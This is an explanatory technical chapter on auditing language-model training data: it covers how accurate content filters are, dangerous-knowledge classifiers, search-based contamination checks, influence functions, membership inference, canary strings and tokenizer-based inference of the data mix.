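A June 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, did include human judgements. It tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that check prompts and replies while a chatbot is in use) on sentences from about 103,000 web pages. The filters were the Shutterstock and HateBase lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

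Stranisci and colleagues calculated how often the Shutterstock list flagged mentions of different groups, using only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender), as well as 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. Because the sentences were preselected, these percentages are not removal rates. The earlier benchmark, which did not preselect its sentences, found removal rates of a few per cent.

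A gap of this kind can appear even if the list flags equal shares of each group's sentences. Suppose the list flags 2% of all sentences about transgender people and 2% of all sentences about cisgender people, and the other three filters flag a further 0.6% of the transgender sentences and a further 2% of the cisgender ones. The list then accounts for 77% of the flagged transgender sentences and 50% of the flagged cisgender ones. For women, the list did remove more in the earlier benchmark. To check whether the same is true for transgender people, an auditor would need to recalculate the rates over all the sentences in the sample.

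The rates for Central America are the most extreme in the audit. Of the sentences referring to the region that at least one filter flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3%, and the guardrails Qwen3Guard and Llama-Guard flagged 98.7% and 95.9%. HateBase flagged only 0.2%, HateBERT 0.4% and Dolma's classifier 8.1%. The most likely explanation is that most of these sentences came from pornographic pages that use nationalities as labels. Sexual vocabulary would set off the Shutterstock list and the guardrails but not the hate-speech filters. Ordinary sentences about, say, Guatemalan elections would not affect the rates because no filter would flag them.

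A few websites could also have supplied most of the sentences. Stranisci and colleagues treated each sentence as independent when they calculated the margins of error for these rates, so hundreds of near-identical lines from one site would count as hundreds of independent observations. Their table of regional rates gives no sentence counts. They have released their data, so an auditor could check by reading the Central American sentences and counting the pages they came from. Until someone does, the 99.3% rate is not good evidence that filters remove ordinary writing about the region.

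Two undergraduate linguistics students read 500 sentences to provide the human judgements. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence that explains how someone scrapes a wart to examine it.

The filters' precision could differ from 11.5%, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are harder than average. The students also judged single sentences, whereas filters such as C4's delete whole pages, and a harmless sentence can come from a harmful page. The researchers asked the students whether they would remove each text, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. A developer with a narrower aim might want to remove a text that the students would keep.

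The students gave the same answer 85% of the time. But both usually chose to keep the text, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

That is only moderate agreement, so the 88.5% would probably change with different readers. It would have to change a great deal before the filters looked accurate on these sentences.

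The guardrails can also help find text that the filters missed. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged as unsafe. Over two-thirds of Llama-Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was designed to detect. But the guardrail MD-Judge placed 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and offensive portrayals of groups, which most of the filters do target, so an auditor should label those sentences by hand first.

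### Six classifiers for weapons text

Developers may also have no labelled examples for testing filters for dangerous knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares six classifiers for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Classifier | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Prompted (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model, checks the text against a written policy |
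| Fine-tuned | A much smaller language model learns from labelled examples |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful text predict the document |
| FastText | Weighs the words and word pairs in the document |
| Name matching | Measures how densely the document mentions listed dangerous items |

To test the classifiers, the team had language models write harmless and harmful documents. The harmless ones contained answers to biology and chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The harmful ones contained answers to questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The team scored each classifier, except name matching, by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R) and is high only when both are high. The best prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94.

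Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan and tried adding either the prompted classifier or name matching to it. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, keeping the number of documents equal. Adding name matching brought no consistent benefit. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step did worse, producing a model that scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which the prompted classifier had performed best. Developers should therefore test a filter on hand-labelled pages from the real corpus, even if they can label only a few hundred.

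The fine-tuned classifier worked best alone. At the chosen threshold of 0.939, it reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the headline 33% reduction is the drop in accuracy above guessing, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, natural science, prose or code, but the results for mathematics were noisier.

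These results show that the filter had an effect, but not how much target text it missed. The researchers read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the target, which is evidence of precision, but they gave no estimate of recall on real pages. The remaining score could therefore come from documents the filter missed, or from ordinary science that helps a model answer the questions. The unfiltered model was only a little better than guessing, which leaves little room to measure an improvement.

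### Choosing the threshold

Most classifiers give each document a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to remove a document. The table uses invented error rates to show how that choice might affect the filtering of a billion documents that include a million targets.

| Threshold | Recall | Targets left | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 100,000 | 1 million | 47% |
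| Medium | 98% | 20,000 | 10 million | 9% |
| Low | 99.8% | 2,000 | 50 million | 2% |

Moving from the high to the medium threshold removes about 110 harmless documents for each extra target document caught. Moving from medium to low removes about 2,200 for each. Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how few target documents would be enough to teach the model, and on what the harmless documents contain.

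OpenAI favoured recall in filtering DALL·E 2's training data, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget. This argument is good when the lost material is easy to replace, but weaker when the filter removes a little from hundreds of subjects, because the developer may never notice what needs replacing.

Researchers can accept a more wasteful filter than product developers can. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a blocklist meant to remove nearly all writing about AI, to test how such writing affects a model's behaviour. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the filtered models still did about as well as others on general tests. The paper nevertheless describes the blocklist as unsuitable for production models.

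General tests can miss the damage from a low threshold, because the harmless documents a filter removes tend to come from neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly hurt performance in biology and chemistry. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, therefore measured the effect on biology as well. They trained models with 3% to 50% of tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens harmed biology less than deleting whole documents. A developer who wants high recall can therefore limit the damage by removing smaller pieces of text. This would also have saved much of the long material that C4's blocklist deleted.

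Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier could still be highly effective if they lowered its threshold and trained the model with enough computing power. This is encouraging for developers who can't build an accurate filter, but they will lose more harmless text. An auditor should ask for precision and recall at several thresholds, and for test results on the neighbouring subjects. If the developer calculated precision and recall on the same labelled sample it used to choose the threshold, the figures will be too favourable, and the auditor should measure them again on a fresh sample.

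## Searching an open corpus and tracing outputs to their sources

Random sampling can put an upper limit on how much a filter missed, but it rarely finds the missed documents. An auditor who has the whole corpus can search for them directly. Without the corpus, the nearest substitute is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data.

### Exact search and what a count of zero means

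Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is "cat sat on the mat", "mat", "on the mat", "sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the mat", "the mat". Sorting puts both occurrences of "the" next to each other. The software finds the first and last entries that begin with the query by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens, and calculates the count from their positions.

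An index of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days to build on one large server and needs 10 TB of disk. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and used it to search 46 TB of web pages, though fetching a matching document takes longer.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead of a query. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long and use uncommon words, and fetches up to ten documents for each. For a 32-billion-weight Olmo 2 model, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, midtraining and post-training data in about 4.5 seconds per answer. If a model answers a question on a supposedly excluded subject, OLMoTrace is a quick way to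 look for the leak. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The model may have learned the fact from another page that words it differently.

A count of zero shows that the exact string is absent from the indexed copy. The auditor must still check that the developer trained on this copy and that it covers every stage of training. An exact search can also miss text that differs slightly from the query. Infini-gram mini is case-sensitive, so a search for "death cap" misses a page that has only "Death Cap", and a stray line break from a badly converted PDF can hide a phrase.

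Before relying on a count of zero, an auditor should confirm that the index works by searching for a passage known to be in the corpus. The best queries are short, distinctive terms, tried in several spellings and languages. Finding no instance of "amatoxin", the name for the death cap's main group of poisons, is much better evidence of absence than finding no instance of a whole sentence about it. A failed search can also point to near misses, because the longest match for the opening of a query is always in one of the two entries next to where the query would fall. In the example above, "the dog" would fall between "the cat" and "the mat".

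Even a careful search can miss the same information when it is worded differently. A paraphrase, a translation or a language model's summary of the pharmacist's page on mushrooms could convey most of its content without repeating a sentence. Computer code has a similar problem when variables are renamed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on snippets changed in this way. Each new name broke the match, and in passages longer than 15 tokens the tool was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source highly.

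### Searching by meaning

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows inexact matches at the level of individual words. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with related meanings. It accepts close substitutes for words in the query and a few added or missing words, so a search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympics silver medalist". On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches finish within 0.28 seconds.

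Yoneda and colleagues tried it on 2,564 test questions. Exact search flagged 338 of them as present in the corpus, and the looser search flagged 36 more. They read all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches, including 11 that were the same problem with different numbers. Because the tool compares single words, it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would probably miss a paraphrase that rearranges the sentence.

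Embedding search can find such a paraphrase because an embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity, a·b ÷ (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its earlier training data, then looked for the passages closest to each question in four tests. Embedding the 260 GB of text took about two days on eight high-end GPUs.

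Many close matches were false. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the search found some exact copies, but most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, about 40% of the matches in the top 0.1% by similarity covered the same task as the test question. Above a similarity of 0.8, 60–85% of matches were real. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a language model judge each pair, and checked it against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The model accepted at most 5.5% of the false matches but missed up to 30% of some kinds of real ones.

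An auditor searching for nerve-agent instructions would have the same difficulty, since news reports and treaty texts about nerve agents would also score highly. A person or a model has to read the results. Searching a 1% sample also can't show that a text is absent from the corpus, because the corpus would need to contain about 300 scattered copies for the text to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

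### Thirteen-word matching

Test questions are a good case for comparing these methods, because the developer has a complete list of what it wants to remove. Most developers look for shared runs of words, often 13 words long. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open dataset, sets out the steps:

1. Convert the test questions to lower case and drop common words such as "the".
2. Cut what remains into every overlapping run of 13 words.
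3. Discard runs that are standard exam instructions, or that also occur in the practice questions published with the test.
4. Search the corpus for the remaining runs.

A question with 20 words left after the first step contains eight 13-word runs (20 − 13 + 1). All eight include the 8th to 13th words, so changing any one of those six words hides the question.

Developers also disagree on how much overlap should count. Marin treats a single match as enough, but Reflection does not. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses runs of eight and states that its search will not find paraphrased or translated questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that overlap rates are not directly comparable when searches use different run lengths and clean-up rules.

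Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* that models score higher on tests whose vocabulary resembles that of the training corpus. Leaked questions could have produced the same pattern, so they checked for leaks with 13-word matching. They searched up to a million documents from each of four corpora and counted a test item as matched if any 13-word run from it appeared. For nine of the twelve tests, fewer than 0.3% of items matched in any corpus. The other three had their highest rates in FineWeb-Edu: 11.25% for BoolQ, 4.91% for SciQ and 1.39% for MMLU. The BoolQ matches are less worrying than they look, because that test asks yes-or-no questions about a passage it supplies, and a copy of the passage doesn't contain the answer label.

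The low rates partly reflect the small samples. Kim and colleagues matched 0.64% of MMLU items in a sample of the DCLM web corpus. Xu and colleagues searched all 16.7 TB of DCLM's main version and found 27.7% of the 1,000 MMLU questions they tried, even though their rule was stricter for most questions, requiring at least 80% of a question's 50-character strings to appear. A low rate in a sample is therefore poor evidence that the whole corpus is clean. Across all the tests Xu and colleagues checked against that corpus, 82.6% of the matched questions appeared with the correct answer.

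Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much 13-word matching misses by applying it to the real matches from their embedding search. It would have removed 6.09% of the matches for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.10% of the matches for MBPP. All the standard methods they tried, combined, would have removed 10.87% and 0.57%, respectively.

These figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, whether or not anybody copied it. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and almost any large collection of Python code will include such a function. This definition may be too broad for deciding whether a test has leaked, but it suits an audit of dangerous knowledge, where the concern is what a model can learn from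 a text.

### The reworded questions in Soofi S

In July 2026 a German consortium had to correct its report on Soofi S, an open German and English model, because reworded test questions had entered the training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) traces the questions to a midtraining dataset of about 3.3 billion tokens that was supposed to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 tests.

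One source was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA has no practice questions, and the whole test carries the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by label, so the dataset included paraphrases of the real test in English and machine-translated German. Held warns of the same problem in his account of Marin's data.

The team had tracked test scores throughout midtraining and noticed nothing wrong. The score on GPQA's Diamond subset rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, while the score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose by 18.3 points. Outsiders found the questions by examining the published dataset. The consortium then checked the rest of the dataset and found the same problem with three more tests, none of which was part of the model's reported results.

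The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and released a corrected dataset. It now checks every source against a list of approved splits, based on the original descriptions by each test's creators. It also searches the final training mix for runs of words shared with its tests, but this alone would probably have missed many of the paraphrases. The source check is more useful, and auditors can apply it to other exclusions. If a developer deletes virology papers from its web crawl but has a language model write practice questions from a dataset that includes them, the training data will still contain virology, reworded. Auditors should therefore ask what source material went into every machine-written dataset.

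### Influence functions

Search finds text that resembles a query. Data attribution estimates which training examples changed the model's output, whatever their wording. The best-known method uses influence functions. For a training example z and some quantity f, the influence is approximately

I(z, f) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the set of weights in the trained model.
- f is whatever the auditor wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a correct answer. Its gradient, ∇f, lists how quickly f changes as each weight changes.
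- L(z, θ) is the model's loss on z. Its gradient lists how quickly that loss changes with each weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes how strongly the rest of the data holds the weights in place, and its inverse converts the push from z into an estimated movement of the weights.

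The result estimates how much f would change if training included one extra copy of z. Reversing the sign gives the estimated effect of removing a copy.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is also its prediction, and three training examples: 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on each example is ½(θ − z)², training sets θ to their average, 3. Let f be the prediction, so ∇f = 1. Each example contributes 1 to the second derivative, so H = 3. For the example z = 6, the gradient of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3, and the influence is −1 × ⅓ × (−3) = 1. Removing the 6 should therefore lower the prediction from 3 to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change, because it is an approximation for small changes to the training data, and this one removes a third of the examples.

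For a model with ten billion weights, H would have 10²⁰ entries, so practical methods must approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse and colleagues, did this for four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. Because the patterns of influence varied significantly with model size, the researchers were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the larger assistant whose answers they were studying. They also analysed only pretrained models, so their results can show where a possible response came from but not why post-training led the assistant to prefer it.

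Newer methods have made attribution more practical, and libraries such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) package it for use with large models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that avoids retraining by using copies of the model that the developer saved during the original run. The same paper discusses a 2025 study of fact tracing, the search for the training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact. The study found that highly influential passages do not always state the fact, although the gap between influencing the answer and stating the fact narrows with scale. An auditor looking for a leak may therefore need attribution as well as search, because a keyword search could miss some of the passages behind an answer.

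### Using attribution to study missing text

Attribution methods score the examples they are given, normally the training corpus, so a document that a filter deleted won't appear in the ranking. If a model answers a question about mushroom poisoning wrongly, the method will list the documents that most influenced the wrong answer, but the list won't show that a filter deleted a better page.

Attribution can still help when an ability survives a filter that was meant to remove it. The auditor sets f to the model's performance on that ability and ranks the remaining documents by their influence on f. For GPT-2's French, this would probably have turned up some of the English pages that quoted French phrases beside their translations. The influence may be spread over thousands of pages, each with a tiny score, so adding up the scores by website or topic is also useful.

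The formula can also estimate the effect of a document that was not in the training data, since it requires only the document's text and the trained model. In the small example, a new training value of 10 has a loss gradient of 3 − 10 = −7, so its influence is 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3, and the predicted new value of θ is 5.3. Retraining on all four numbers gives 4.75. An auditor with access to the documents a filter removed could score each one this way to find those most likely to restore a missing ability. The estimates will be less reliable for large sets, because thousands of new documents can move the weights much further than the formula assumes.

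Choosing new documents just because they resemble earlier influential ones is risky. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to show it next. A model that has already learned basic toxicology from a set of textbooks may gain little from another textbook like them.

### Retraining with and without a set

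The strongest test is to train one model with a set of documents and another without it. Both runs should use the same architecture and number of tokens, with neutral text replacing the removed set. The auditor should repeat both with several random seeds, since even models trained on identical data differ slightly. Retraining for every document would take too much compute, so attribution can help choose which sets to test. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, and its retraining checks took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or about a month on an eight-GPU machine.

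Kim and colleagues retrained a small model to test whether leaked questions explained one of their results. Choosing DCLM documents with vocabulary similar to the tests had raised the model's average score by 4.13 points over a random selection. They deleted the documents that 13-word matching had flagged, selected again and retrained. The gain was still 3.40 points, so exact copies explain little of it. The 0.73-point difference could be partly noise, since their repeated runs often varied by a quarter to half a point. Paraphrased questions would have remained in both versions.

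To test the effect of paraphrases, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on 10,000 examples, with or without 500 reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on the reworded questions scored about 10 to 11 points higher on other MuSR questions. But the reworded questions made up 5% of the training examples, and for Olmo 3 part of the gap arose because the model trained without them got worse. In a separate experiment, training on close matches that weren't real duplicates barely changed the MuSR score, which suggests that the false matches from embedding search taught the model little about the test.

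Removing test questions does not always make a measurable difference. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compared models trained with and without a step that removed text overlapping with tests, and neither had a consistent advantage.

A result like that can mean that the model learned nothing useful from the removed documents, or that it learned the same things from other documents. Suppose two collections of medical notes both explain how amatoxins damage the liver. Removing either one might have no effect, because the model can still learn from the other. To check, the auditor has to train a model without both collections and compare it with models trained with only one of them. A variant of the test keeps the documents but masks the loss on selected tokens. Small models make these comparisons practical, but a larger model may learn from mentions too rare for a small one to pick up, so an auditor should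 repeat the most important comparison at the largest size the budget allows.

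## Inferring exclusions when the corpus is secret

Most developers publish neither their corpus nor their filters, so an outside auditor often has only the finished model. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so a text from the corpus should be slightly more probable than a similar text from elsewhere. Membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a text was in the corpus. It requires the probability that the model assigns to each token, which many chat services hide.

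### The Min-K% score

A text's average loss is a poor guide to membership, because a model can predict clichés and standard phrases whether or not it has seen that particular text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K% that uses only the hardest tokens:

1. Record the log-probability of every token, given the tokens before it.
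2. Keep the K% of tokens with the lowest values. Shi and colleagues used 20%.
3. Average those values, and call the text a member of the corpus if the average is above a chosen threshold.

The sentence "Boil the roots twice before you grind them into flour" has ten tokens if each word counts as one. With K = 20, the score is the average log probability of the two least likely tokens. If these are "roots", at 1%, and "twice", at 2%, the natural logarithms of their probabilities are −4.61 and −3.91, so the sentence scores −4.26. If the model had given them 0.1% and 0.2%, the score would be −6.56. With a threshold of −5, the auditor would conclude that the sentence was in the corpus in the first case but not in the second, because unfamiliar text usually contains a few very unlikely words, which training on the text would have made more probable.

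Shi and colleagues tested the Min-K% score on WikiMIA, a benchmark they made from Wikipedia articles about events. The members were 394 articles from before 2017, and the non-members were 394 from 2023 onwards, too recent for the models to have seen. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shi and colleagues then applied Min-K% to excerpts from 100 copyrighted books. For nearly 90 of the books, it marked more than half the excerpts as part of GPT-3's training data.

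### Tests that detected the date

WikiMIA's members and non-members also differ in age, which turned out to explain most of the membership tests' success. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple classifier on the words in the articles, without using any language model. When set to wrongly flag 5% of non-members, it identified 94.7% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership test. Similar methods beat the published results on all eight benchmarks they examined.

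In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct check with Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public corpus, the Pile. They replaced WikiMIA's old articles with equally old Wikipedia text that the Pile's creators had held back from training. Min-K% still separated this text from WikiMIA's newer articles with an AUC of 0.7, although the models had been trained on neither.

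Membership inference tests are barely better than guessing when the training and non-training texts come from the same period. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared the Pile's training text with its held-back text from the same period. None of the five tests had an AUC above 0.6 on any source except computer code. On Wikipedia articles and the largest Pythia model, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.517, which rose to 0.719 when newer articles were used as the non-training text.

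Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why tests struggle to detect whether a model was trained on a given text. Developers train on a huge corpus, usually for about one pass, so a single text has little effect on the weights. Unseen texts also overlap heavily with seen ones. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in a held-back biomedical paper also appeared in the training text. The tests also fail easily when a text is slightly edited. When the researchers replaced one random token in texts from the corpus, two of the tests flagged fewer of these near-copies as training text than they did unseen texts. An auditor who tests the published version of a document could therefore miss a lightly edited copy in the corpus.

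Researchers still use the flawed benchmark. *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates a new score on WikiMIA, but also on Duan and colleagues' date-matched data. An auditor who reads that a method works should first check how the researchers chose the non-members.

### Stronger tests and the position in 2026

The weak results could have come from weak tests. Min-K% doesn't estimate how probable a text would have been without training on it. LiRA, a stronger method, does this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the target model's loss resembles. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried this at scale by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights each.

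When models saw each text once, as in ordinary training, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was 0.553 for the largest model. For a smaller model, ten passes through the data raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. Results for individual texts were unstable, and many would flip if the training data came in a different order. Half the texts in the pool were members, but of the 1,000 that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 287 were not.

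The most informative measurement so far is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026). Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, using the original data in the original order but replacing about 0.2% of it with new documents. They chose these by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The developer's released model, which was not trained on the inserted documents, served as a nearly perfect reference.

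The main comparison used 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, with one copy of one document from each pair inserted into the training data. In 85.4% of the pairs, the inserted document became more probable relative to the reference than its partner did. But the effect was small compared with the variation between documents, so at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the test caught only 3.8% of members. An outside auditor would not have such a good reference, and without one, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527.

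With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full research papers. It detected 79% of papers inserted eight times, though that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their initial gain by the end. The experiment covers only midtraining, and the signal from the preceding four trillion tokens of pretraining could be weaker or stronger.

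### What a negative result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks a document is as likely to be in the corpus as not, and applies a test with the rates that Banaei and colleagues measured. Out of 1,000 documents in the corpus, the test flags 38 and misses 962. Out of 1,000 that are not, it flags 10 and correctly passes 990. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a document was in the corpus after a negative result is

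P(in corpus | negative) = (0.5 × 0.962) ÷ (0.5 × 0.962 + 0.5 × 0.990) ≈ 0.493

The auditor's estimated probability that the text was in the corpus has fallen from 50% to 49.3%. Even with the 52% detection rate for StackExchange posts, a negative result would lower it only to about 33%.

A positive result is better evidence here, since 38 of the 48 flagged documents (79%) were in the corpus. But this test, like a filter, is less precise when its targets are rare. If only one in 500 of the tested documents had been in the corpus, fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be in it.

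### Pooling many documents

The same rates are much more useful for a whole collection. Out of 1,000 documents, the test would flag about 10, give or take three, if none were in the corpus, and about 38 if all were. Dataset inference uses this difference to test whether a developer trained on a collection. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference on language models works only with several documents at a time.

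Maini and colleagues' version of dataset inference needs a suspect set and a comparison set of similar texts that the developer cannot have had, such as an author's unpublished drafts. The auditor calculates 52 membership scores for each text, then uses half the texts to learn which combination of scores best separates the two sets. A statistical test on the other half checks whether that combination still separates them. With 1,000 texts from each set, the method correctly identified the training text in all 20 parts of the Pile and gave no false positives when both sets were unseen. For models whose probabilities are hidden, *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes training the model further on part of the suspect set. The model's outputs on the rest of the set change more if the original corpus included the suspect set.

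Banaei and colleagues estimate that, with their unusually good reference model, 13 matched pairs would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a developer trained on a collection. With an earlier published checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) as the reference, the number rises to 87.

The hard part is choosing the comparison set. Adding thousands of research papers to the training data also raised the probability of similar papers that the researchers had left out, and this increase was nearly twice the effect of training on a paper directly. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

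Even a perfectly matched comparison set can mislead if other people have written about the suspect text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, imagine that J.K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model whose developer removed every excerpt from the books would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about "Leo Osborne", because it had learned the name from reviews and fan pages. They argue that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for a model with a secret corpus, because doing so would require retraining it without the text.

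Partial leaks are a further problem for an exclusion audit. The 80% figure assumes that the developer trained on every document in the suspect set. If a filter removed nine-tenths of them, the average effect would be a tenth as large. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it would rise from 13 to more than 1,000. A clean result from a small collection can therefore be evidence that the developer didn't use all of it, but can't show that a filter removed nearly all of it.

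### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random marker that an author puts in a document. Benchmark creators use canaries so that developers can keep test questions out of training by searching for the string and deleting every page that contains it. An auditor can then give the trained model the beginning of the string and see whether it produces the rest. If the missing part is eight hexadecimal digits, the chance of a correct guess is about one in 4.3 billion. A model that completes the canary has almost certainly learned it from its training data, so the exclusion failed for at least one page. That page may have been a discussion that quoted the string but none of the questions, so the auditor should test for the questions separately.

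A model's failure to complete the canary string is weak evidence that the questions were excluded, because models can rarely recite text they have seen only once. Hayes and colleagues tested one of their smaller models on the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly ranked among the most likely to have been in its training data, and found that even the easiest to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts. The developer may also have trained on a copy of the questions without the canary, or on reworded questions, as happened with Soofi S.

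Zhang and colleagues describe a more sensitive test. A publisher makes a list of possible strings, picks one at random and adds it to a page. After the model's release, the publisher ranks all the strings by the model's loss, lowest first. If the real string was not in the training data, it is equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top k of N strings is at most k/N, or 1% for the top ten of 1,000. Unlike ordinary membership inference, this gives a known false-alarm rate, as long as nobody copies the string to other pages. But the test may miss a string the model saw only once. In their example, Zhang and colleagues also hide the string in a web page's code, so a parser that keeps only the visible text would remove the string and leave the article in the corpus.

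### What a tokenizer reveals

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, offers evidence about the corpus as a whole. Most developers build one by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, mostly single letters in English. It finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. Many developers publish the ordered list of merges. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the order to estimate how much of the sample was computer code and how much was in each language.

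Suppose "th" makes up 3% of letter pairs in English and 0.5% in German, while "ch" makes up 0.5% in English and 2.5% in German. (These figures are invented.) If the tokenizer merged "th" before "ch", then "th" must have been more common in the sample. With w as the share of English and the rest German,

3w + 0.5(1 − w) > 0.5w + 2.5(1 − w)

so w is greater than about 44%. Every further merge adds similar constraints, and together they can narrow the answer to a small range.

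The method precisely recovered the proportions for tokenizers whose sample text the researchers knew. For commercial models, it estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's and Claude's tokenizers was code. These figures describe the tokenizer's sample, and a developer can train the model on a different mix. Some developers also reuse tokenizers, and the same analysis found that Llama 3's extends GPT-3.5's. An auditor can use the method to question a claim about languages, but it is too coarse to show whether a developer removed a few thousand pages on nerve agents.

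### Why weights cannot prove exclusion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer cannot prove from the weights alone that a document was not in the corpus, because training with the document and training without it can produce the same weights. They were studying requests to delete a person's data from a finished model, but the argument applies equally to data that a developer says it never used.

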